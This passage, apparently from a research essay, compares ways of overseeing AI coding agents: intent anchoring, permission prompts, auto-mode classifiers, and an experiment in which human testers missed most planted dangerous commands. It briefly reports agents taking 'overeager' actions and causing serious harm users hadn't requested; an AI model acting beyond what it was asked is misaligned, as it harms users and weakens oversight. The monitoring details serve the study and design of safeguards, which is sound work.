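| Policy specification | The user writes rules for the agent | 14 |
| Trust labelling | The user marks which data to trust | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | A model checks the agent's actions against the user's prompt | 0 |

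Wang and colleagues conclude that all 21 systems keep a human in the security loop, but they use the phrase broadly. They count a developer who chose the permitted folders months earlier, even if nobody approves individual commands.

Intent anchoring means treating the user's prompt as a fixed reference and validating all later actions against it. A category check does roughly this, since it derives the expected categories of command from the request and compares every command with them. It fits the definition best when a language model chooses the categories. If the developer declares the permitted categories, the check is closer to policy specification, and if it asks the developer about each flagged command, it also involves runtime approval.

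The count of zero was doubtful in April and is hard to defend now. Claude Code's auto mode launched on 24 March. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes that day's documentation, which describes a classifier that "decides whether the action matches what you asked for". Codex's Auto-review followed in late April and Cursor's in late May.

All three products let many actions run without comparing them with the request, so none qualifies on a strict reading. A looser reading, under which all three qualify, seems fairer because the unchecked actions are mostly ones that a sandbox contains or that the developer can easily undo. No deployed product is known to use the exact rule that K(c) must be a subset of E(t).

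This also weakens Wang and colleagues' argument that the absence of intent anchoring is evidence that developers had learned from experience to rely on people. Within a few months, two of the products they name had made a model the first reviewer for many users. Their other arguments, which don't depend on the count, are that requests are often vague, that only the user knows some of the relevant context, and that an attacker can try to mislead a model that guards another model.

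### Do people catch what automation misses?

Frequent prompts wear people down. In two short tests of Copilot's default mode, Visual Studio Magazine (2026) counted nine and 13 stops for approval. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But many users also take steps to avoid the prompts, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

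The best direct evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89.0% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

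In the experiment, the testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Requiring both the testers and auto mode to approve each command would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

This probably understates what a careful developer would catch. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. They also couldn't use the knowledge that makes a developer's judgement valuable, such as which server is live or which branch a colleague still needs. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the commands it used were dangerous regardless of the task.

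Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Developers chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and the harm ratings came from a model.

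There is some evidence that people catch actions that automation misses. Some of the 52 overeager actions Anthropic collected came from sessions in which an employee had refused them, and the classifier would have allowed 17% of the 52. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the allowed actions an employee had refused. But it calls auto mode arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it recommends human review for important changes to live systems.

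The evidence favours automating routine decisions and asking the developer only the few questions that nobody else can answer. One of these is whether the developer agreed to an action, which is the question Claude Code's classifier most often got wrong. When a command looks dangerous and the request is vague, asking the developer is better than having a model guess.

Developers may also judge a whole plan more carefully than a single command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap must come from users rejecting harmless plans that aren't what they wanted. Even so, a plan is a promising place to show developers the expected categories, because many are already prepared to reject it.
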